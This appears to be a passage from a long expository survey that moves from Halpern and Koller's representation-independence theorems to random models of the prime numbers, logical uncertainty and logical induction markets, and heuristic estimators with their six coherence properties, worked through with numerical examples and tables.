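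"Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference", by Halpern and Koller, considers procedures that take a knowledge base of statements about probabilities, select a set of the distributions that satisfy it, and conclude whatever is true in all the selected ones. Deduction selects every distribution that satisfies the knowledge base. Maximum entropy selects only the one with the highest entropy.

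A translation *f* assigns to each set of states in one language a set of states in another, and preserves "or" and "not". It is faithful if S is a subset of T exactly when *f*(S) is a subset of *f*(T), so translating neither adds nor removes logical information. For example, translating both "rain" and "wind" as "storm" is not faithful, because it adds the information that they always occur together. A procedure is representation-independent if, for every faithful translation *f*, it yields a conclusion θ from a knowledge base KB exactly when it yields *f*(θ) from *f*(KB).

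The first theorem shows that a representation-independent procedure is essentially deduction when the knowledge base states only certainties, such as "all penguins are birds", or nothing at all. If the procedure concludes that a probability lies strictly between α and β, then the knowledge base already entails that the probability is at least α and at most β. For an event that the knowledge base leaves open, the procedure can conclude at most that the probability is neither 0 nor 1.

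The color example shows why. Suppose that, given no information, a procedure assigns "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Translating "colorful" as "red" is faithful, so "red" must also have probability α, as must "blue" and "green". Translating it as "red, blue or green" is also faithful, so this has probability α. But an object has only one color, so the three probabilities add up to 3α, which cannot equal α. The full proof applies the same argument to bounds. If a procedure yields a probability above 1/10 for some open event, we can translate that event into each of eleven mutually exclusive events, whose probabilities would add up to more than 1.

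The result doesn't extend to every knowledge base that contains probabilities. A procedure that concludes P(S) ≥ 1/3 whenever the knowledge base is equivalent to P(S) ≥ 1/4, and otherwise only deduces, is representation-independent, though it has no practical use. Halpern and Koller claimed in 1995 that a weak condition about irrelevant information excludes such cases, but withdrew the claim after Manfred Jaeger refuted it in 1996. They now use a stronger condition, robustness, which requires that conclusions stated in one language stay the same when we add a statement that links that language to another without restricting what is possible in the first. Under mild assumptions about which knowledge bases a procedure accepts, every robust procedure is essentially deduction, whatever the knowledge base. Their abstract states the result more loosely, for any representation-independent procedure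 that "ignores irrelevant information".

The last theorem matters most for ARC. If a procedure treats two subjects as independent whenever the knowledge base has information about only one of them, it isn't representation-independent. The following example uses the idea of the proof.

1. All we know is that a coin lands heads with a probability *a* between 1/3 and 2/3. Let *b* be the unknown probability of rain tomorrow.
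2. Call it a match if we get both heads and rain, or neither. If the two are independent, a match has probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). This is a weighted average of *a* and 1 − *a*, so it is at least 1/3 whatever *b* is.
3. Now describe the coin together with a playing card drawn from a deck. Translate "heads" as "heads" and "match" as "the card is a spade". This is faithful, because a match, like a spade, is possible with either side of the coin. So the card must be a spade with probability at least 1/3.
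4. By the same argument, so must a heart, a diamond and a club. The four probabilities would add up to at least 4/3.

The translation in step 3 turns "rain" into "heads and a spade, or tails and some other suit", which is as contrived as "grue". One could reasonably object that no one would describe the weather this way. The color argument is harder to dismiss, since "red" is an ordinary word and "colorful" means "red, blue or green" here. Heuristic estimators face a related problem, because two circuits that compute the same function can get different estimates.

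### Letting the language carry information

A natural reply is that answers should depend on the language, because someone who chooses the words "red", "blue" and "green" instead of "colorful" shows which distinctions she considers important. Halpern and Koller compare this with machine learning, where researchers have long accepted that no program can learn from examples without some prior bias.

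They also give a case that doesn't fit the reply that the choice of language carries information. One robot has sensors for temperature and motion, another has sensors for color and distance, and each describes the world in terms of its own sensors. Neither has observed anything yet, but both can express the distance to a certain tree. If language carries information, the robots may assign different probabilities to that distance, and would have to change them if they swapped sensors. Somebody's choice of vocabulary can express their beliefs, but the hardware may also determine the vocabulary.

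Halpern and Koller's compromise is to require the same answers only under translations that somebody considers reasonable. We might accept replacing "colorful" with "red, blue or green" but not "red" with "sparrow". They start from a set of prior distributions for each language. Given a knowledge base, their procedure replaces each prior μ with the distribution μ′ that satisfies the knowledge base and minimizes the relative entropy, the sum of μ′(x) log(μ′(x)/μ(x)) over all states x. When the knowledge base contains only certainties, this is ordinary conditioning. They prove that a faithful translation preserves the answers exactly when every prior for one language has a counterpart for the other that gives translated events the same probabilities.

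Maximum entropy is the case with a single prior that gives every state the same probability. Its answers therefore stay the same under exactly those translations that turn each state into the same number of states. The "grue" translation does this, but the "colorful" translation does not, because it turns the colorful state into three states and leaves the colorless state as one.

To keep independence as a default, we can instead start from the set of all priors under which separate subjects, such as color and weather, are independent. The answers then stay the same however we redescribe each subject on its own. The coin and card translation is no longer a problem, because it mixes two subjects. But when we know nothing, the procedure no longer gives a number for "colorful", because the priors include every possible value. We can conclude only that the probability of "colorful and rainy"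 is the probability of "colorful" times the probability of "rainy". The division into subjects comes from how the language's states factor into independent choices, so whoever designs the language still decides what to presume independent.

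## Random models of the prime numbers

Halpern and Koller let the designer of a language decide which subjects to presume independent. Mathematicians who study prime numbers make the same decision informally, and they can check the resulting estimates by counting. Many of these estimates are unproven but agree with the counts to several digits.

Arithmetic determines whether 1,000,003 is prime, so it seems odd at first to speak of the probability that a number is prime. Pólya (1959), in *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers*, compared this to the use of probability in describing a gas. Classical mechanics determines the outcome of every collision between two molecules, yet physicists describe the velocities of all the molecules by a probability distribution.

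### Cramér's model

The prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896, implies that about one in every ln x whole numbers near x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about one in 7 near a thousand and one in 14 near a million. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned this density into a random model, in which each whole number n is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. He conjectured that what holds for almost all sets produced this way also holds for the real primes.

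In Cramér's model, the expected number of primes up to x is the sum of 1/ln n over all n from 2 to x (Ekedahl 2005, *Prime number heuristics*). For x = 1,000,000 this sum is about 78,630, and the true number of primes is 78,498. The count in such a random set typically differs from its average by about 270, so a difference of about 130 is unremarkable. But Cramér chose the probabilities to match the density of the primes, so this agreement is a weak test of the model.

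Twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, give a better one. If whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 2 is, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for all n below a million gives about 6,247 pairs, but the true number is 8,169. The model's count typically varies by about 85, so chance can't account for a shortfall of 1,922.

### The Hardy–Littlewood correction

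Cramér's model doesn't account for divisibility, so half of its large "primes" are even. If n is a real prime above 2, then n + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. In 1923, before Cramér's model existed, the British mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a formula for twin primes that allows for such effects. They reached it by a difficult technique called the circle method. The American Mathematical Society's column *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* credits a simpler derivation from probability to Lord Cherwell, who had been Winston Churchill's scientific adviser.

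Caldwell's *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) applies the simpler method to many kinds of primes. For twin primes, we find how often each prime p divides neither n nor n + 2, and divide that by how often p would divide neither of two unrelated numbers.

| p | Divides neither n nor n + 2 | Divides neither of two unrelated numbers | Ratio | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
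| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.37 |

The ratios approach 1 as the primes grow, and their product over all primes is about 1.3203. Multiplying the first estimate by this number gives 8,248 twin prime pairs below a million, which is 79 more than the true count, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The formula remains accurate as far as anyone has counted. Below 10¹⁵ there are 1,177,209,242,304 pairs, and the formula is off by less than one part in a million. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, found that the corrected model describes twin primes better than Cramér's model describes the primes. Still, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

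The corrected estimate still assumes that divisibility by 3 is independent of divisibility by 5, and that n and n + 2 are related only through small primes. In 2012 the mathematician Terence Tao stated this way of assuming independence as two rules. His basic heuristic is to treat events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. If there is an obvious correlation but no sign of any further one, his advanced heuristic is to treat the events as conditionally independent given whatever causes the correlation, as we did with the two wet streets and the weather.

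### Neighboring numbers

The basic heuristic applies in the same way to pairs of consecutive integers, x and x + 1. It predicts about 6,247 prime pairs below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many overall. In fact the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Hardy and Littlewood's correction accounts for this. Since 2 always divides x or x + 1, the factor for p = 2 is zero, and so is the whole product.

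Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The model predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or three would not be surprising. The model's probabilities measure this uncertainty from chance, but not the risk that someone will notice a connection the model left out. The prediction about neighbors, for example, had probability 1 and was wrong. Caldwell gives a similar case. Summing 1/ln(3ⁿ − 1) over all n suggests infinitely many primes of the form 3ⁿ − 1, but all these numbers are even, so 2 is the only prime among them.

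Other connections are much harder to notice than parity. Tao's example is the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. The nth powers become rarer at a known rate, so we can estimate how often the sum of two of them happens to be another nth power. For squares this predicts infinitely many solutions, which is correct. For powers above the third it predicts finitely many, which agrees with Fermat's last theorem. For cubes it predicts infinitely many, though very sparse, but there are no solutions in positive whole numbers. Tao attributes the error to the algebra of the equation. For cubes, the equation defines an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which known solutions can be combined into new ones, so its solutions don't occur independently of one another.

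### Pólya's prime pairs

Pólya's article was about how people arrive at such formulas. D. H. Lehmer and his wife had counted, for every even distance d up to 70, the primes below 30 million that have another prime exactly d above them. There were 152,892 at distance 2 and 304,867 at distance 6, almost twice as many. Pólya printed the ratio of each of the 35 counts to the count at distance 2 and invited his readers to find the rule. Doubling d hardly changes the ratio, but introducing a prime factor of 3 into d doubles it, a factor of 5 multiplies it by 4/3, and a factor of 7 by 6/5. This pattern suggests that the ratio is the product of (p − 1)/(p − 2) over all odd primes p that divide d.

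| Distance d | Pairs compared with d = 2, counted | By the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9940 | 2.0000 |
| 10 | 1.3317 | 1.3333 |
| 30 | 2.6632 | 2.6667 |
| 70 | 1.5977 | 1.6000 |

None of the 35 ratios differs from the rule by more than about 0.006. Pólya then looked for an explanation. If a prime p divides d, it divides n + d exactly when it divides n, so p divides neither number for p − 1 of every p consecutive values of n. If p does not divide d, this holds for only p − 2 of them. Multiplying over all primes gives the rule, provided that divisibility by one prime is independent of divisibility by another. His only grounds for this assumption were that physicists make it too, because "interdependent probabilities are so much more difficult to handle".

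He then showed that the assumption is false. A number x is prime if no prime up to √x divides it. If these divisibilities were independent, the probability that x is prime would be the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to √x, which is about 1.12/ln x for large x. The true density is 1/ln x, so the estimate is 12 percent too high. Near a million it gives 8.1 primes per hundred numbers instead of 7.2. Including every prime below x gives 0.56/ln x, which is far too low, because a number with no prime factor up to √x is already prime and the larger primes rule out nothing more.

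For a fixed set of primes, the independence assumption is harmless. For example, remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5 run through all 30 combinations equally often. The assumption causes errors when the set of primes grows with x. Pólya compensated for this by including primes up to x^0.56. He chose that cutoff only because it gives 1/ln x, and said that he did not pretend to understand why it does. The ratios in his table are unaffected because the same error appears in both counts and cancels. Caldwell's method also avoids the problem, since it starts from the proven density 1/ln x and uses the small primes only to correct it.

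Christiano and colleagues also multiply over all primes below x, but obtain 1/ln x. They use the formula to determine how common the smaller primes are, instead of using the actual primes, and solve for the density. Putting in the actual primes, as Pólya did, makes the estimate worse, because accurate information about the primes reveals an error that doesn't show up in the other calculation.

Pólya concluded that the same patterns of plausible reasoning guide mathematicians and physicists, and sometimes mislead them. Both guess a law from data, look for a mechanism that would produce it, and test the mechanism on a case where they know the answer. Here, the last step revealed the false assumption.

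### Short intervals

Cramér's model also predicts how evenly the primes are spread. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) state in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* that if intervals near x have a length y that grows faster than (ln x)², the number of "primes" in each is close to y/ln x, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as x grows. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the real primes. If the length is any fixed power of ln x, such as (ln x)³, which is about 2,600 near a million, then however large x gets, some intervals of that length contain more primes than predicted, and others fewer, by at least a fixed proportion.

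The unevenness again comes from small primes. Of every 30 consecutive numbers, 8 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a stretch of 13 numbers contains about 3.5 of them on average. But the stretch from 30k + 11 to 30k + 23 always contains five, at 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. In the long run primes are equally common in all eight positions, so these stretches contain on average 44 percent more primes than a typical stretch of 13. With only three small primes, the effect disappears in longer stretches. Maier's proof uses more small primes as x grows, so the unevenness persists in stretches whose length is any fixed power of ln x.

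Atle Selberg had shown that almost all intervals of these lengths agree with the model, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how regularly the primes are distributed. On the same assumption, every interval near x agrees if its length is a little more than √x (*Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes*, 2023). Maier's result matters for questions about extremes, such as the largest gap between neighboring primes. Cramér's model predicts that the largest gap up to x is about (ln x)². In *Primes in short intervals* (2020), Granville and Lumley think that Cramér was wrong to ignore small primes, and that allowing for them raises the figure to at least 1.12 (ln x)².

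The known gaps don't show which prediction is right. The largest known gap relative to (ln x)² is 1,132 numbers long and follows a prime near 1.7 × 10¹⁵. It is 0.92 (ln x)², below both predictions. Curves built on either constant fit the record gaps closely once smaller terms are added. According to Granville and Lumley, nobody has given a good reason for the shortfall, although they trace part of it to applying formulas for very large numbers to numbers that are too small.

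### The last digits of consecutive primes

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending is equally common in the long run. Independence would therefore make all 16 combinations for a prime and the next one about equally frequent, at 6.25 million each among the first hundred million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, counted them. In millions, the results were:

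| | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime ends in 1 | 4.62 | 7.43 | 7.50 | 5.44 |
| Prime ends in 3 | 6.01 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 7.50 |
| Prime ends in 7 | 6.37 | 6.76 | 4.44 | 7.43 |
| Prime ends in 9 | 7.99 | 6.37 | 6.01 | 4.62 |

Consecutive primes end in the same digit less often than expected. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan argued that this bias is too strong to be explained by the fact that numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come between a prime ending in 1 and the next number ending in 1, because too few large primes are followed by another prime within 10. A later addition to Wolf's *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) relates the pattern to the most common gap in the range examined, which is 6 and leads from a final 1 to a final 7. As Pólya found, a gap of 6 is common because it is divisible by 3.

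The full explanation uses the Hardy–Littlewood correction. For n + h to be the next prime after n, both must be prime and every number between them must be composite. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan expanded this condition into a sum over sets of positions between n and n + h, each with its own correction for small primes. They kept the sets of two positions and discarded the larger ones, arguing from an earlier theorem that the larger ones nearly cancel on average. For two primes in a row with the same last digit, the result is the independent estimate multiplied by about

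1 − 1.5 (ln ln x)/(ln x) − 0.34/(ln x).

This gives 4.8 million for the pairs ending in 1, much closer than 6.25 million to the actual 4.62 million. Their more exact integral comes closer still. Below 10¹² it predicts 8.63 billion pairs of consecutive primes that both leave remainder 1 on division by 3. The actual number is 8.60 billion, and independence predicts 9.40 billion. The bias shrinks as the numbers grow, but so slowly that it would still be almost 4 percent for primes of up to 100 digits.

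This explanation relied on a correction that was 93 years old. A few mathematicians had noticed the bias before, and Avner Ash and colleagues had begun to derive it from the same conjecture, but their formula was too complicated to show whether the bias would ever fade. Explaining the bias required only working out what accepted facts about small primes implied.

### Deciding which correlations to include

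Tao's rules depend on what counts as an obvious reason for a correlation, and he conceded that this judgment is subjective and ad hoc. Cramér ignored divisibility by small primes, Hardy and Littlewood accounted for it, and Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan accounted for it in pairs of numbers but not in larger sets. Each choice can be defended for the question its author asked. Divisibility by small primes makes no difference to the estimated number of primes below a million, but it changes the estimate for twin primes by about a third and reduces the estimate for pairs of consecutive integers to zero. Mathematicians judge whether it matters partly from experience and partly by comparing the estimate with tabulated counts.

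Even the best practitioners can get this judgment wrong. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that any pattern of spacings recurs infinitely often among the primes unless divisibility by some small prime rules it out. Because primes become rarer, they also conjectured that no later stretch of k numbers contains more primes than the first k numbers. Both conjectures follow naturally from treating the primes as random apart from their density and small divisors. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that at least one of the two is false. Caldwell gives a later example by Tony Forbes, a pattern of 4,954 numbers that no small prime rules out and that would fit into a stretch of 48,098, although there are fewer than 4,954 primes up to 48,098.

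Reiter's logic would have given two extensions here. Most mathematicians give up the second conjecture, because the first has passed many more tests. The computer checks would not have led them to do this, since the second conjecture held in every interval anyone had examined. Hensley and Richards suspected that nobody would ever find a counterexample to it.

Hardy and Littlewood apologized for offering formulas without proof, and wrote that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics". Christiano and colleagues are less reserved about heuristic arguments and want a formal estimator that would accept them. They took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, and judged that they could find a convincing argument from presumed independence for more than three-quarters of the conjectures and that Cramér's model was enough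 for about 30 percent. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they graded their own arguments and had no way to measure how often equally convincing ones could be found for false conclusions.

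## Probabilities for unproved mathematical sentences

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably say there is a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. This violates the laws of probability, which require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Whether the digit is a 7 follows from arithmetic, so she must be as sure of the correct answer as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. She has to look at a hidden coin to find out how it landed, but she can work out the digit by thinking. Her uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty, and the requirement that she have none is called logical omniscience.

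The statistician I. J. Good pointed out the problem in 1950. The usual defense of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she is certain to lose. A bookmaker might pay her 10 cents for a promise to pay him a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, he profits, but he can be sure of this beforehand only if he has calculated the digit and she hasn't. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's probabilities need to respect only the logical facts she knows. Under his proposal, she must give B at least as high a probability as A only once she has learned that A implies B.

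Hacking's proposal doesn't determine what she should believe before she learns this, and learning it can mislead her. Suppose she gives a conjecture φ and another sentence ψ probability 1/2 each and treats them as independent. Someone proves to her that φ implies ψ. This rules out the case in which φ is true and ψ is false, so her probability for φ falls to 1/3. He then proves that if φ is false, some other sentence with probability 1/2 is true, and her probability for φ returns to 1/2. By choosing which theorems to prove, he can raise and lower it without ever telling her anything false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes such behavior to the fact that no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory.

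In 2004 Haim Gaifman, a logician who had worked on probabilities for sentences since the 1960s, proposed that a reasoner's probabilities need to be coherent only within a finite stock of sentences. The stock contains sentences that bear on her question, together with the deductions she can carry out among them. For the digit of π, it might contain the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" and the fact that exactly one of them is true. Her ten probabilities must then add up to 1, and if she has no reason to favor any digit, each is 1/10. A larger stock may give different probabilities, and Gaifman accepted this dependence on context.

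### Priors over all sentences

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, sets aside limits on computation. It turns the desired properties of a prior probability over all the sentences of a rich logic into exact conditions, and proves that probabilities meeting all of them exist. One desired property is that observations can confirm universal laws, which they can't do under Carnap's c* in an infinite population. Gaifman had supplied the condition for this in 1964. The probability that every number has a property must be the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that the first *n* numbers all have it. If a law starts with probability 0.2, the probability that its first *n* instances all hold falls toward 0.2. Once those instances are confirmed, the law's probability is 0.2 divided by the probability they had at the start, so it tends to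 1 as *n* grows.

Gaifman's condition is too strong for arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a calculation can check each instance. If the conjecture is true, the laws of probability give every instance probability 1, and the condition then gives the conjecture probability 1, even if nobody can prove it. A program could eventually get all claims of this kind right by giving each one probability 1 until it found a counterexample, but its probabilities for all other sentences could not also converge to coherent ones. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that the problem remains under a much weaker coherence requirement, and that no program can approximate the probabilities of Hutter and colleagues.

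Demski's prior, published in 2012, does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. To define it, we draw sentences at random, short ones more often than long ones, and keep each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. Every consistent sentence, including any consistent law, has positive probability because we might draw it first. But the claim that a law has an exception also has positive probability if it is consistent, even when no calculation would ever find the exception. So the law's probability doesn't always approach 1 as we check more instances.

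No program can always tell whether sentences contradict each other, but a program can assume that they don't until it finds a contradiction, and its estimates then converge to Demski's probabilities. Convergence alone is a weak guarantee, because a program could give probability 1 to both "this computation outputs 0" and "this computation outputs 1" until it had finished the computation, and still converge to the right answer. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) therefore proposes a test for the estimates a program makes before it converges. About 30 percent of the powers of 3 begin with the digit 1, so a program should quickly arrive at a probability of about 30 percent that a power too large to calculate begins with 1.

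### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, published the following year, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at her own probabilities. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day *n*, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

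The traders are programs. On day *n*, each has a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, to produce a rule that turns the prices so far into orders. The rule must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price changes the order only slightly. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit any price for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader with a continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

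We value a trader's cash and shares on a given day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, over all days, are bounded below but not above, so that it makes unlimited gains at limited risk. The simplest example is a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that have no proof. Suppose φ and ψ are two such sentences, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining assignment.

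A market is called a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument much as Hacking had wanted, since it protects the reasoner only against bookmakers whose computation is also limited.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm sets its prices as follows:

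1. List all the polynomial-time traders.
2. Enter each trader many times, with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. Combine the entries into one fund, which takes in more of them each day. Later entries get smaller weights, so that the possible losses of all of them together are finite.
4. Each day, find prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because its orders are continuous.

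If some trader could exploit this market, that trader's entry with a large enough budget would gain without limit. The other entries together can lose only a finite amount, so the fund would gain without limit too. But step 4 keeps the fund's total gains below a fixed sum, so no trader can exploit the market.

A hypothetical fund with two traders shows how this produces a probability. The first trader buys when a share costs less than 10 cents and sells when it costs more, in proportion to the difference. The second does the same around 30 cents, but trades a third as heavily. Their orders cancel at 15 cents, the average of 10 and 30 cents weighted by how heavily each trades. If 10 cents is the right price, the second trader loses money on average until its budget runs out, and then only the first influences the price.

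### The far digits of π

Let the *n*th sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. This function grows so fast that by *n* = 4 nobody could write out its value. Each sentence is short, and a long enough calculation would settle it, but no trader has enough time to do the calculation.

Suppose the market kept pricing these sentences at 15 cents. A trader could sell one share, wait until the deductive process settled that digit, and then sell another. If one digit in ten is a 7, it would take in 150 dollars over 1,000 sales and pay out about 100. It would never have more than one unsettled share, and although it might have an unlucky run, its gains would eventually outgrow any loss. The criterion rules this out, so the price can't stay at 15 cents. A trader that buys shares could exploit a price of 5 cents in the same way,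 so the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* converges to 10 cents. The price of each sentence goes to 0 or 1 dollar after the process settles it.

This assumes that no rule available to the traders can pick out a subset of these digits of π in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Mathematicians generally expect this to be true, but nobody has proved it. Gaifman's reasoner reached 10 percent because it found no reason to favor any digit, whereas a logical inductor reaches it because it would lose money to the traders at other prices.

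### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in a good reasoner. They built the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow from the criterion.

The price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could forever buy it low and sell it high. The limiting prices are coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Demski's prior was already coherent in this sense, and the new results concern prices before proofs are found. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to 1, however long its proof is. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but no general proof of this exists, the probability the market assigns on day *n* to the program giving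 one of these outputs on the *n*th input still tends to 1, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) notes that the logician Gottlob Frege considered mathematics poor ground for induction because it lacks the uniformity of other fields. These theorems don't assume uniformity. If the truth of the sentences follows a pattern that a trader can use, the prices come to reflect that pattern, and if it looks random, the prices settle at the frequency of true sentences.

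The market is also well calibrated in a limited sense. If the share of true sentences among those it prices near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80 percent, but it may not converge. Suppose sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different far-off digit of π determines whether each batch is all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but at the end of a large batch at least 90 percent of the sentences so far will have turned out the same way, so the prices will look badly wrong.

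Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In the limit, the market's prices strictly dominate the universal measure descended from Solomonoff's work. Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't refute the logical induction criterion, because constructing the troublesome sequence would require a trader to compute the market's prices, which it can't do within its time limit. The prices can't satisfy Gaifman's condition on universal laws, because no computable method can combine it with coherence in the limit.

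Ten properties follow from one criterion, which is better support than Carnap could offer for c*, since he checked it against judgments one at a time. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of these properties, because it may achieve them only in the limit or with errors that shrink very slowly.

### Slow guarantees and single arguments

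The proofs give no bound on how long the prices take to become reasonable. In the π example, the trader that corrects the price has to wait for each digit before it bets on the next, and the waits soon become too long to be physically possible. If we replaced the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the market would still be a logical inductor, because the floor and ceiling in the criterion are bounds over all time. So no finite record of prices could show that a market violates the criterion.

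The algorithm is also far too slow to run. Every day it has to search for suitable prices and check each trader's budget against every assignment of true and false that the theorems allow, and each further unsettled sentence can double the number of assignments. Giving the traders less time would speed up the market, but the market would then detect fewer patterns. The algorithm also can't focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

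Logical induction remains a reference point for theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces the problem through programs that read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. A version with a limited budget either finds the proof in time or doesn't. To act on partial evidence, it would need something like probabilities for unproved sentences, and logical induction is one way to supply them.

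A limitation that matters more for heuristic arguments is that a logical inductor takes theorems as input, but not heuristic arguments. If someone works out the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many twin primes, the criterion doesn't specify how much the conjecture's price should rise that day. A trader that used such arguments to predict how many twin primes a given range contains would make money as the counts came in, and would gain influence over other prices, including the conjecture's. But a trader that made equally accurate predictions without any argument would gain just as much influence, and one that used a sound but unfamiliar kind of argument would have little influence until it had built up a track record.

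Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that bases its estimates on the content of arguments. Given the argument for the twin prime conjecture, it should assign the conjecture a probability close to 1, and it should revise that estimate only if a further argument undermines one of the independence assumptions and suggests another estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues compare their reasoner to Hardy receiving unproved formulas from the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy begins to trust the rest, which he could do without ever learning how Ramanujan found them.

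## Heuristic estimators and their coherence properties

Christiano and colleagues model the heuristic estimator on the proof verifier. A verifier that rejects an invalid proof leaves open whether the statement is true, but the estimator always returns a number. If a quantity X is 1 when some statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate of X is a probability that the statement is true.

The estimator takes a set of arguments because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle whether a statement is true. If Alice gives a reason to think that a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think that it is false, the estimator has to combine the two reasons. When the arguments don't show how two quantities X and Y are related, it uses the presumption of independence. Christiano and colleagues consider this default almost inevitable for anyone who must give an estimate,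 since there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one.

Combining arguments can itself require the presumption of independence. One of their examples is a road network in which every road has a positive weight. A round trip visits each town once, its weight is the product of its roads' weights, and the task is to estimate the total weight of all round trips. Alice improves a naive estimate by taking account of the roads that leave each town, and Bob by taking account of the roads that enter it. If Alice's argument alone would double the estimate and Bob's alone would triple it, presuming independence means multiplying it by six. This works well for many networks, but when a few roads have most of the weight, the result can be much worse than the naive estimate. Suppose we draw as many roads as there are towns, at random and in proportion to their weight. To form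 a round trip, the draws must leave each town once and enter each town once. Drawing the same heavy road twice breaks both requirements, so they are correlated. Presuming independence only among draws without repeats largely fixes the estimate.

### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they do not specify a language for arguments or a rule for evaluating them.

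| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a constant is that constant, whatever the arguments. |
| Linearity | With the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. |
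| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has exactly defined "no bearing on X" or "no reason to think". In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

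They show what linearity rules out with an estimator they consider extremely unreasonable. Its arguments are proofs that X lies between two bounds, and it returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. But we can only prove that each product is 0 or 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each, and its estimates add up to 2. Treating A and B as independent fair coins gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product, and these estimates add up to 1.

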